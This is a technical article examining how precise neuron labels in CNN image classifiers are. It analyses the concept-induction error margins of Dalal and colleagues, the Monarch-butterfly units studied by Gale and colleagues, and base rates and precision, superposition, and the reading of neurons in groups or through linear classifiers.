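The margins for "buffet" fail at every threshold. At 20%, the level Dalal and colleagues use to explain the method, the rate more than doubles. The label may be the cause. Concept induction's first choice for this neuron was "sideboard", a piece of furniture also called a buffet, but the neuron fires for only 21% of sideboard pictures. It fires for 95% of the pictures collected for GPT-4's label, "Dining Room". If it responds to dining rooms, every dining room without a buffet is a potential false positive.

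"Cross_walk" shows a different pattern. Fewer ADE20K photographs than Google pictures activate neuron 1, but the activations are stronger. Among the non-target pictures that activate it, about 5% of those from Google exceed the 40% threshold, compared with 46% of those from ADE20K. The researchers recorded each neuron's maximum on ADE20K, and the network was trained on photographs from the same collection, so strong responses may be more common there. Some of the 77 photographs above the threshold may also show crossings that the workers missed.

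### The 132 significance tests

Dalal and colleagues tested 132 margins, one for each of 33 concepts at each of four thresholds. For each margin, they used a Mann-Whitney test to check whether the rate was higher for the Google pictures than for ADE20K. They counted a concept as confirmed at a threshold if the p-value was below 0.05. At each threshold, they then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the confirmed concepts, ranking the changes by size to see whether the decreases outweighed the increases.

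The two middle columns below come from comparing the printed rates directly.

| Threshold | Concepts called confirmed | Confirmed concepts with a higher rate in ADE20K | All 33 concepts: higher rate in ADE20K | Wilcoxon p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Above 20% | 15 | 2 | 5 | 0.0004 |
| Above 40% | 21 | 8 | 15 | 0.048 |
| Above 60% | 23 | 11 | 18 | 0.058 |

Dalal and colleagues describe a consistent fall in false positives and conclude that the margins carry over to new data. That is a fair description of the two lower thresholds, where 28 of the 33 rates fall, but at 60% more than half rise. Many of these increases are a fraction of a percentage point, but the margins there are small too, and for "cross_walk" the rate is more than five times as high. The higher thresholds are what make the method attractive, because the margins there look low enough to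 rely on.

Of the 72 confirmed results, 21 have a higher rate in ADE20K, which is the opposite of what the test was meant to establish. For example, the rate for "cross_walk" above 40% rises from 1.5% to 9.8%, yet the result is listed as confirmed with a p-value of 0.0006.

The p-values cannot come from the rates printed beside them. For a group of four skyscraper neurons, no Google picture exceeds the 60% threshold and one of the 864 ADE20K photographs does. A difference of one photograph cannot produce a p-value as small as the one listed, about 6 × 10⁻²⁶. The researchers may have compared the activation values instead, which would show a difference between the two collections but not that the false-positive rate had fallen.

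The Wilcoxon tests have the same problem, since they include only the concepts that had passed the first test. At the zero threshold, the five concepts with a higher rate in ADE20K are all among the 20 left out. The 13 that remain all have a lower rate, so the p-value of 0.0001 is the chance of 13 coin tosses all coming up heads. At 60%, the result is not significant even after this selection. The 2026 paper gives the p-value as 0.058 but states in the text that the results are significant at every threshold. The mistake goes back to 2024, when Dalal and colleagues printed "<0.05" in the main table and 0.058 in the appendix.

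Some of the 1,050 photographs may also have been used before. They come from the collection that the researchers used to train the network and find the labels, and the researchers don't say whether they excluded photographs from those earlier stages. The check also uses the same network. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler describe the group's original result as a single example, and the error margins come from that same example.

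### Choosing the non-target pictures

A false-positive rate is an average over the pictures the researcher counts as non-target, so it depends on the mix of those pictures. Suppose a crosswalk neuron fires for 80% of streets without a crossing and for 5% of indoor scenes. Its false-positive rate is 12.5% if one non-target picture in ten shows a street and the rest show indoor scenes, but 42.5% if half show streets.

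The published figures for neuron 43 show how much this can matter. All of them count any activation above zero.

| Non-target pictures | Neuron 43's label | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K photographs | central_reservation | 44.9% |
| Google pictures for GPT-4's other labels | Outdoor Urban Scene | 57.9% |
| Google pictures for CLIP-Dissect's other labels | highways | 61.9% |
| Google pictures for the other first-ranked concept-induction labels | central_reservation | 85.0% |
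| Google pictures for the other second-ranked concept-induction labels | central_reservation | 90.1% |

The label changes in two of the rows, which accounts for some of the variation. The last two rows have the same label and almost the same target pictures but differ by five points. The last figure is from the appendix to *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect mostly chose names of rooms and scenes, whereas concept induction chose many small objects, such as saucepans and soap dispensers. A search for a saucepan tends to return close-ups on a plain background. The network never trained on such pictures, and neuron 43 may respond to them for reasons unrelated to roads.

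Using the other neurons' labels as non-targets requires no new pictures, but the mix of non-target pictures then depends on which labels the method produced, and some of those labels overlap. The non-target pictures for neuron 0, "building", include pictures collected for "skyscraper" and "fire_escape", most of which presumably show buildings. The neuron's false-positive rate of 72.3% therefore includes correct responses to those buildings. The overlap may also help explain why "building" was the only concept-induction label to fail the Mann-Whitney test.

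Unrelated pictures, by contrast, can make a label look more precise than it is. A neuron that responds to streets in general doesn't fire for most bathrooms and kitchens, so a non-target set full of them makes "crosswalk" look like a precise label. Pictures of streets without a crosswalk could expose the mistake, because they share almost everything with the target pictures except the labelled object. Closely related concepts are therefore the harder test, and the one that can show whether a label is too narrow.

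Dalal and colleagues did not run this test for neuron 1, but its response to GPT-4's label, "Street Scene", gives a rough idea of the outcome. The neuron fires for 92.1% of Google's pictures for that label, slightly more than for crosswalks. If half of those pictures contain a crossing and the neuron fires for every one that does, it must also fire for about 84% of the rest, nearly three times its overall false-positive rate of 28.9%. The rate would be much lower only if well over half of the pictures contained crossings.

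## From false-positive rate to precision: base rates and thresholds

When neuron 1 fires, the probability that the photograph shows a crosswalk depends on the neuron's recall (88.7%), its false-positive rate (28.9%) and the base rate, or how common crosswalks are.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Out of *N* images, *bN* show the concept, and the neuron fires for *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* images do not show it, and the neuron fires for *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the first number of firings divided by the total, and *N* cancels out:

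precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. Here it turns P(fires | concept) into P(concept | fires).

Neuron 62 has the label "buffet". If any activation above zero counts as firing, it fires for 83.6% of buffet pictures and 32.7% of other pictures. The table shows the results of applying these two rates to 1,000 images at three base rates.

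| Images that show a buffet | Buffet images that fire the neuron | Other images that fire it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 324 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 84 | 294 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 418 | 164 | 72% |

The neuron and the threshold are the same in all three rows. If buffets are rare, almost every firing is a false positive, even though the neuron fires for five out of six buffets.

### The error margin as a probability of error

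Dalal and colleagues treat the 12.4% error margin for "buffet" above the 20% threshold as an upper limit on the share of detections that are wrong. They describe error margins in general as the likelihood that an input activating the neuron falls under its label.

Bayes' rule shows when that reading is correct. The share of detections that are wrong is one minus precision, or *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Requiring this to be no larger than *f* and rearranging gives:

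*b* ÷ (1 − *b*) ≥ (1 − *f*) ÷ *r*

For "buffet" above the 20% threshold, *f* is 0.124. Recall at that threshold is unknown but cannot exceed 83.6%, the recall at a threshold of zero. Even if recall stayed at 83.6%, the right-hand side would be 1.05, so at least 51% of all images would have to show a buffet. If recall fell to 50%, the minimum would be 64%.

Few collections of photographs contain that many buffets. Recall would still be 83.6%, but 57% of detections would be wrong if one image in ten showed a buffet, and 94% if one in 100 did.

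Dalal and colleagues checked their margins on ADE20K photographs, which allow a more direct test. The percentages they print for "buffet" are exact fractions of 887, so 887 photographs must have counted as showing no buffet. Of these, 229 activated the neuron above the 20% threshold. If the analysis used all 1,050 photographs, the other 163 counted as buffets. Even if the neuron detected all 163, 229 of its 392 detections (58%) would be wrong.

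The error margin implies that about 124 of 1,000 new photographs without a buffet should activate the neuron above the threshold, provided they resemble the photographs used to measure the margin. False alarms should therefore make up no more than about 12.4% of all images, whatever the base rate. This may explain the confusion, because "12.4% of cases" is a fair upper limit on false alarms if a case is any image shown to the network.

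### The claim of high recall and high precision

In 2024, Dalal and colleagues wrote that labelled neurons tend to have "relatively low precision", but their 2026 paper presents the same error-margin analysis as evidence that their method achieves "high recall as well as precision". In a table in that paper comparing six families of explanation methods, they list only concept induction as offering both.

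Precision can be estimated from the pictures set aside for the significance tests, which total 713 across the 20 confirmed labels. Neuron 1 fires for 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures and for 28.9% of the other 666, or about 193, so its precision on this set is about 18%. For neuron 43, "central_reservation", the same calculation gives 39 correct firings and about 575 wrong ones, a precision of 6%. Neuron 41, "open_fireplace, coffee_table", has the highest precision of the 20, at about 20%.

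These figures are low partly because each label applies to only 3% to 7% of the images. For neuron 1 to reach 90% precision when any activation counts as a detection, about 75% of the images would have to show crosswalks. For neuron 43, 89% would have to show central reservations, and someone who guessed "central reservation" every time without looking at the neuron would then be right almost as often.

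Precision could be much higher at the 40% or 60% threshold, but the claim needs high recall at the same threshold, and recall there is unknown.

### A ratio that does not depend on the base rate

Bayes' rule has a simpler form in odds. If one image in ten shows a buffet, the odds of a buffet are 1 to 9. When the neuron fires, the odds become:

odds after firing = odds before firing × (*r* ÷ *f*)

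The ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which medical statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio, measures how much a firing should change the estimated odds that the concept is present. If the ratio is 1, the neuron fires equally often with and without the concept, so a firing is no evidence either way. For "buffet" the ratio is 2.6, which raises odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) to 2.6 to 9 (22%).

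The ratio makes it possible to compare neurons without choosing a base rate first. The table shows the ratio for four neurons, counting any activation above zero as firing, and the resulting precision at each of three base rates.

| Neuron and label | Recall ÷ false-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 100 | Precision at 1 in 10 | Precision at 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, open_fireplace, coffee_table | 5.4 | 5% | 38% | 84% |
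| 1, cross_walk | 3.1 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| 62, buffet | 2.6 | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| 43, central_reservation | 1.1 | 1% | 11% | 53% |

Neuron 41 has the highest ratio of the 20 confirmed neurons and neuron 43 the lowest. The median is about 1.5.

For some of these neurons, not firing is stronger evidence than firing. Neuron 1 multiplies the odds of a crosswalk by 3.1 when it fires and divides them by 6.3 when it doesn't, because it fails to fire for 71% of other images but only 11% of crosswalks. Neuron 43 multiplies the odds by just 1.1 when it fires and divides them by 3.4 when it doesn't, so a user would learn more from the images that do not activate it.

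The ratio still depends on which non-target images the researcher chose, because *f* depends on them, and it applies to only one threshold. Neuron 1 fires above 40% of its maximum for 1.5% of the non-target Google pictures, so its ratio at that threshold would exceed 3.1 as long as its recall stayed above 5%. Raising the threshold could therefore increase precision a lot, but the neuron would also miss more crosswalks.

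### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They showed AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, they recorded the activations of more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers.

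One of these units, fc6.1199, responds to Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 are Monarchs, so a threshold that selects only those 60 images gives a precision of 98%. However, the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so this threshold misses 1,182 of them and recall is only 5%. The unit's activation is zero for 72 Monarchs, so no threshold above zero could detect them.

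To find a threshold that takes account of both errors, Gale and colleagues used a score called informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate. A score of 1 means the unit separates the class perfectly, and 0 means it fires equally often for the class and for everything else. For each unit, they tried every class and every threshold and kept the highest score, the maximum informedness. Unit fc6.1199 scores 0.82 for the Monarch class. They report that, at the threshold that gives this score, more than 99% of the images that make the unit fire are not Monarchs.

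The table compares the two thresholds. The second row gives upper limits, which follow from the 72 Monarchs with zero activation and the informedness of 0.82.

| Threshold | Monarchs that fire the unit, of 1,241 | Other images that fire it, of 720,295 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the 60 strongest images | 59 | 1 | 5% | 98% |
| At maximum informedness | at most 1,169 | at most about 88,000 | at most 94% | about 1% |

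Informedness gives equal weight to recall and the false-positive rate, although recall is measured on 1,241 Monarch images and the false-positive rate on 720,295 other images. At these sizes, a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 12% produce about 75 false alarms for every Monarch detected. If the set had equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, the same rates would give a precision of 89%.

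A threshold between these two would give intermediate results, and the best choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a few clear examples of Monarchs should use the high threshold, while someone who wants to find nearly every Monarch and can check the results by hand might prefer the low one. Reporting the precision at the high threshold beside the recall at the low one would be misleading, because it would make the unit look better than it is at either threshold.

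### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Gale and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the proportion of images outside the class that exceed the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. But they report a false alarm rate above 99% for unit 3290, another Monarch unit, and explain that over 99% of the images that activate the unit are not Monarchs, which is the false discovery rate.

Only the second meaning fits their other figures. Unit 3290 has the highest maximum informedness of any unit, 0.91. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, and recall can't exceed 100%, so the false-positive rate can be at most 9%, not 99%.

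"Over 99%" is also slightly too high, given the number of Monarchs in the set. With 100% recall and a 9% false-positive rate, unit 3290 would fire for all 1,241 Monarchs and about 65,000 other images, so 98.1% of its firings would be wrong. That is the maximum, because lower recall with the same informedness would mean a smaller share of wrong firings. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 98.7% for fc6.1199. Even so, nearly all the firings are false alarms.

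### Why the average activation can mislead

Gale and colleagues compared these results with an earlier measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. It compares a unit's average activation for one class with its average for all the others:

selectivity = (average for the class − average for other images) ÷ (average for the class + average for other images)

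The score is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the unit is active only for that class. Unit fc6.1199 scores 0.92, so its average activation for Monarchs is 24 times its average for other images. Tens of thousands of other images also activate the unit, but its activation is zero for 596,734 of the 721,536 images, which lowers the average for other images.

Gale and colleagues give a more extreme example using invented data, in which a unit that responds to only one image gets a perfect selectivity of 1 for that image's class, despite missing every other member. Conversely, a unit can respond more strongly to every member of one class than to any image outside it and still score only 0.06 if its activations for the other classes are nearly as high.

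The real units show similar problems. Unit fc6.582 has a selectivity of 0.93, but only one of its 100 strongest images belongs to the class it supposedly prefers. Unit fc7.0 has almost the same selectivity for maypoles (0.813) and chainsaws (0.808), but the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly is orangutans, at 14%.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the score is an imperfect measure of the information a unit carries. For example, a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which counts information about several classes, and found similar results.

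### Results for other units and networks

Gale and colleagues found few units in AlexNet that were as selective as fc6.1199. Of the 2,239 units they tested in layer fc7, 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their 60 most activating images in one class. No unit could detect more than 8% of a class without false alarms, and the unit that reached 8% was another Monarch unit. At the threshold of maximum informedness, at least 96% of every unit's firings were false alarms.

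That last result depends heavily on the base rate. Only about one image in 580 is a Monarch, so a unit would have to fire about 580 times as often for Monarchs as for other images for half of its firings to be correct. No hidden unit came close at its threshold of maximum informedness. But a precision of 4% is far better in a collection of 1,000 classes than in a collection of ten.

In a separate experiment, Gale and colleagues used an image generator to create pictures that strongly activate a unit, then asked volunteers whether the pictures had a familiar object, animal or place in common. For 59% of the output units, at least 80% of the volunteers said they did. Less than 5% of the hidden units tested reached that level of agreement. Even a clear answer could be misleading. Volunteers saw dogs in the pictures for unit conv5.183, but the unit's average activation was highest for the class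 "monitor".

They also tested 49 units in the image classifiers VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had labelled these units as bus detectors using Network Dissection, which compares where a unit is active in an image with where the object appears. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet images, including 300 of buses.

Unit 20 in VGG-16, one of the best, fires for 99.0% of the bus images and 49.1% of the others, a ratio of 2.0. Buses appear in 53 of the 100 images that activate it most strongly, but in only 0.6% of all the images that activate it. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit that matched buses best under Network Dissection had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. Across the 49 units, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate ranges from 1.03 to 4.2 when any activation above zero counts as firing.

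Some of the apparent errors may be correct responses, because ImageNet assigns each image only one class, and a picture labelled as traffic lights may also show a bus. Gale and colleagues suggest that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If so, "Monarch butterfly" would be the wrong name, though a more accurate label might have higher precision.

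Measurements published in 2026 are similar. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* gives both rates for 32 confirmed neurons in InceptionV3, a network design about ten years old. The ratio ranges from 1.2 for "pole, handrail" to 3.9 for "dishwasher", with a median of about 1.7. The "crosswalk" neuron has a ratio of 3.5, slightly higher than neuron 1's. If one image in ten showed a dishwasher, the "dishwasher" neuron would have a precision of 30%.

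The study's non-target rates make sense as false-positive rates, meaning the share of pictures of other things that activate the neuron. The study instead describes them as the share of the neuron's target pictures that activate a different neuron. Under that description, the six neurons labelled "snowy_mountain" should have nearly the same rate, because each rate would measure how other neurons respond to snowy mountains. The printed rates for the six run from 40.8% to 68.3%.

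Some recent work uses scores that don't require choosing a threshold. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses AUC to measure how well a neuron's activation separates generated images of its label from random images. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a random image does, so it has the same limitation as the Mann-Whitney test.

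### Whether selective units matter to the network

Morcos and colleagues had also questioned whether networks need selective units to perform well. They set one unit's activation to zero at a time and measured the drop in the network's performance. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the drop (a correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to reduce performance less. They concluded that highly selective units may not be necessary.

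Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a single unit. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

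The same pattern held for many other units. Removing one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in the class most affected, but smaller drops in overall accuracy. The two studies therefore agree on the average effect but interpret it differently.

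Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the test to groups of units. In a VGG-16 network trained on scenes, they removed the four of a layer's 512 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. These four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, while removing the other 492 instead left it at 77.7%.

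These experiments show that the units contribute to particular classes, but not that the labels are precise. A unit that responded to bedding, headboards and soft furniture in general would also help the network recognise bedrooms, and removing it could do similar damage. Unlike a human reader, the network does not have to rely on a single unit. Its later layers combine the bed unit with many others, so the unit can be useful even if most of its firings are not on beds.

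In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that the reliance on removing single units could explain the conflicting results. Removing a unit shows whether a trained network uses it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units, because a network trained without them might perform just as well.

### What "object detector" should mean

The phrase became common after *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which studied a network trained to recognise scenes. Nobody had given the network object labels, so the researchers were surprised to find units that responded to lamps, people and buildings. They showed online workers the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, with the activating region marked. The workers named the common theme and picked out the images that did not fit. About 60% of the units in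 each layer had precision above 75% on this test, and the researchers used only those units when they counted which kinds of concept each layer represents.

As the Monarch unit shows, a test based on the 60 strongest images can miss low recall and frequent false alarms at weaker activations. In a broader test, the researchers in the 2014 study also used units in the last convolutional layer to mark objects in fully annotated photographs, and plotted precision against recall for some of those units. They described many units' performance as very high and found that 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects.

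Bau and colleagues defended the term by citing a unit that responds to airplanes. Their network had learned scene categories such as "runway" and "hangar" but had no category for airplanes. When they tested the unit on ImageNet, a simple threshold separated two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, however rare airplanes are.

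The Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues reject does better on this measure. Its informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, and unit 3290 would score about 95%. The two research teams measured similar behaviour but reached opposite verdicts, largely because one gave both sets of images equal weight and the other counted errors as a share of all firings.

Airplanes account for two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the airplane unit misses 14.4% of airplanes and fires for 14.4% of other images, Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 1% on ImageNet as a whole. On an even mix of airplanes and other images, the unit's precision would be 85.6%.

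Gale and colleagues accept that the choice of definition is partly a matter of terminology. The strictest definition they consider requires perfect recall and specificity. A more moderate one requires a single threshold at which the unit detects most members of the class and most of its firings are correct. The Monarch unit does not meet the moderate definition at either threshold in the table above, because its recall is too low at one and its precision too low at the other.

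The moderate definition has the advantage of requiring both properties at once, but whether a unit meets it depends on the collection of images. At the threshold of maximum informedness, fc6.1199 would qualify in a collection where half the images showed Monarchs, and also in one where a fifth did, with a precision of at least 65%. In ImageNet, where about one image in 580 shows a Monarch, it does not qualify at that threshold.

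## Distributed activation and reading neurons in groups

High false-positive rates did not surprise Dalal and colleagues. They consider it reasonable to assume that a network uses a distributed representation, which spreads information over many neurons, so that each neuron reacts to various things and only several neurons firing together indicate something specific. In such a network, a neuron labelled "skyscraper" can fire for a picture of a river without any fault in the network, because other neurons help to tell the two apart.

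Astral Codex Ten's September 2026 guide, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, includes a small example with three neurons.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | fires | fires | does not fire |
| Chair | fires | does not fire | fires |
| Bread | does not fire | fires | fires |

Suppose each picture shows one of the three things and all three are equally common. A researcher who labels neuron 1 "cat" will measure a recall of 100%. But the neuron also fires for every chair, so its false-positive rate and its precision are both 50%. The researcher can identify cats perfectly by reading neurons 1 and 2 together.

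Even in this example, reading neurons in groups does not prevent every false positive. A picture of a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, so neurons 2 and 3 fire together and wrongly indicate bread.

### More features than neurons

Three neurons form only three pairs, but 64 neurons form 2,016, so a distributed code can hold far more concepts than there are neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is any property of the input that the network tracks. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across the neurons. A layer of 64 neurons can hold only 64 completely separate patterns (in geometric terms, at right angles to one another), but many more that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, like the false signal for bread, which does little harm as long as few features occur in the same input. According to *Finding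 Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), researchers have seen that in very small networks the most common and important features get their own neurons, and rarer ones increasingly share. If large networks do the same, rare concepts are the least likely to have their own neuron. False positives also reduce precision most for rare concepts.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, a network with two features and two neurons could spread each feature over both neurons.

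### Three reasons for firing at something else

A neuron may fire for non-target inputs because it responds to unrelated concepts, because its concept is broader than its label, or because it responds to a visual feature that several concepts share. Only the first makes the neuron polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Any one of these would be a poor label, and no wider category covers all four without also covering most other text. If the concepts activate a neuron to different degrees, its activation level may help separate them. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues (2026) assign each concept a range of activations within a neuron. A threshold has only a lower limit, so it can isolate the concept with the strongest activations but not one in the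 middle. Intervening only within a concept's range damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron.

A label that is too narrow can be corrected by broadening it, without consulting a second neuron. If neuron 3 responds to bedrooms in general, changing its label from "night_table" to "bedroom" turns many of its false positives into correct responses.

The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts may detect a visual feature that they share. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped make it a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) he writes that he now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The Dobermann is a useful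 test because its face is conceptually similar to a cat's but has a different outline.

"V shape" would be a better label than "cat" if the neuron fires for most V-shaped things and for little else. A handful of examples cannot establish whether either condition holds. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

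Some shared features may have no everyday name. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a part of a model that tracks entropy. The researcher would see no connection between the inputs that activate this part and might call it polysemantic.

### The skyscraper neurons

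Dalal and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons are more precise than single ones. Concept induction had given labels containing "skyscraper" to neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 in their scene classifier. The researchers counted a group as firing only if every neuron in it was above the threshold, and measured error margins for groups as they had for single neurons.

The "if independent" column in the table is the product of the individual neurons' false-positive rates, which is how often they would all fire if their errors were unrelated. For neuron 26, the calculation uses its 35.5% rate under its own label, "skyscraper, river".

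| Neurons that must all fire | Recall, above 0 | False-positive rate, above 0 | If independent | False-positive rate, above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | | 21.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | | 26.9% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | | 20.6% |
| 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 38.7% | 7.9% |
| 22, 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 28.3% | 5.5% |
| 54, 63 | 96.1% | 37.1% | 36.4% | 5.6% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 20.0% | 3.0% |
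| 26, 54, 63 | 81.1% | 16.8% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

Reading the neurons as a group improves precision. Neuron 22 fires for more than half of the non-target pictures, but all four neurons fire together for only about one in eight. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 1.8 for neuron 22, 3.3 for the group of three and 6.2 for the group of four. If one picture in ten showed a skyscraper, precision would be 17%, 27% and 41% respectively. The ratio for the group of four is slightly higher than the 5.4 for neuron 41, the highest of the 20 confirmed neurons.

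The improvement is smaller than it would be if the neurons' errors were independent. For neurons 22, 54 and 63, independent errors would give a joint false positive rate of 0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516, or about 20%, instead of the measured 29.1%. Their false positives are correlated, so a picture that wrongly activates one of them is more likely to activate the others. The published rates also imply that about 15% of non-target pictures activate none of the three, compared with 6.5% if the errors were independent.

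Most of the correlation involves neuron 22. When it fires for a non-target picture, neuron 54 also fires 86% of the time, compared with 70% for non-target pictures in general. Neurons 54 and 63 fire together almost exactly as often as chance predicts, at both thresholds in the table. This pair is closer than either neuron's pairing with neuron 22 to a code like the one for cats, chairs and bread, in which neurons share a concept but differ in what else they respond to.

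Correlated errors suggest that the neurons share a response to something besides skyscrapers, perhaps tall buildings or outdoor scenes. Overlapping labels may also contribute, since a picture collected for "building" that shows a skyscraper counts as a false positive for all the neurons. Such pictures are probably few, however, because many of them would raise every pair's rate of shared errors well above the rate expected if errors were independent, and neurons 54 and 63 exceed that rate by less than a percentage point.

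Requiring more neurons to fire also increases the number of misses. Adding neuron 26 to the group of three reduces the false-positive rate from 29.1% to 13.1%, but recall falls from 95.4% to 80.6%. A user who wants to rule out skyscrapers would do better with neuron 22 alone. When it does not fire, the odds of a skyscraper fall by a factor of about 70, although this figure depends on a single missed picture out of 156. When the four neurons in the larger group do not all fire, the odds fall by a factor of only 4.5.

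Part of the gain may come from the group being a stricter test rather than from combining information. Raising neuron 22's threshold would also reduce both false positives and recall. A fair comparison would raise that threshold until the neuron's recall fell to 80.6%, then check whether its false-positive rate was still above 13.1%. The published figures do not allow this comparison because they give recall only at the zero threshold, for both single neurons and groups. The group's recall at the 20% threshold, where its false-positive rate is 0.9%, is therefore unknown.

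The recall figures also cannot all come from the same pictures. Neuron 63 alone has a recall of 94.4%, yet neurons 22 and 63 together have 96.9%. On the same set of pictures, two neurons cannot both fire more often than either one does. Neuron 26's recall of 77.7% for "skyscraper, river" is likewise lower than that of the group of four. Differences of a few points in the recall column may therefore come from differences in the pictures used.

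The researchers found a similar trade-off for "building". Requiring both neurons 0 and 63 to fire, instead of neuron 0 alone, lowers recall from 89.0% to 80.2% and the false-positive rate from 72.3% to 43.4%. On the annotated ADE20K photographs, the pair fired for 11.5% of non-target images. The ADE20K comparison includes only false-positive rates, so the pair may also have detected fewer of the buildings there.

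### Searching for groups

A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ subsets, about 18 billion billion, so Dalal and colleagues tested only combinations of neurons with related labels, such as the four whose labels include "skyscraper". They kept the combinations with a recall above 80%.

The number of subsets is less of an obstacle for small groups. The 50 neurons that ever fire form about 250,000 groups of up to four, and a computer can check all these groups quickly once it has stored every neuron's activation for every picture. The harder problem is that with so many groups and only a few hundred pictures, the best group may score well by luck. Researchers would need to choose the group on one set of pictures and measure its recall and false-positive rate on another.

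Grouping by label avoids much of that risk, but it can miss the most useful groups. In the three-neuron example, a researcher might label neuron 1 "chair" and neuron 2 "bread". Neither label refers to cats, so a researcher grouping by label would never test the pair that identifies them. Grouping by label also tends to select neurons that respond to similar things, and these are likely to share false positives. A better partner for neuron 22 might be a neuron that also fires for skyscrapers but otherwise responds to quite different things.

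### Classifiers trained on the whole layer

A trained classifier can use all 64 neurons without anyone choosing a group. For each confirmed concept, Dalal and colleagues trained two support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, to separate images with the concept from images without it. The input was the layer's 64 activations. The linear version gives each neuron a weight and adds up the results:

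score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*a*₆₄ + *c*

Here *a* is a neuron's activation, *w* is its weight and *c* is a constant. The classifier labels the concept as present if the score is above zero. The nonlinear version can have a curved boundary, which helps if images of the concept form several separate clusters.

Weights make the classifier more flexible than a rule that all neurons must fire. Strong responses from some neurons can make up for a weak response from another, and some neurons can have negative weights. In the three-neuron example, adding neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting neuron 3 gives 2 for a cat and 0 for a chair or bread, so activity in neuron 3 counts as evidence against a cat.

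The classifiers for concept-induction labels reached a mean test accuracy of about 0.92. How good that is depends on what share of the test images showed the concept. If one image in 20 did, a classifier that always predicted "no" would have an accuracy of 0.95. If half did, guessing would give 0.50, and an accuracy of 0.92 would mean that recall and specificity average 0.92.

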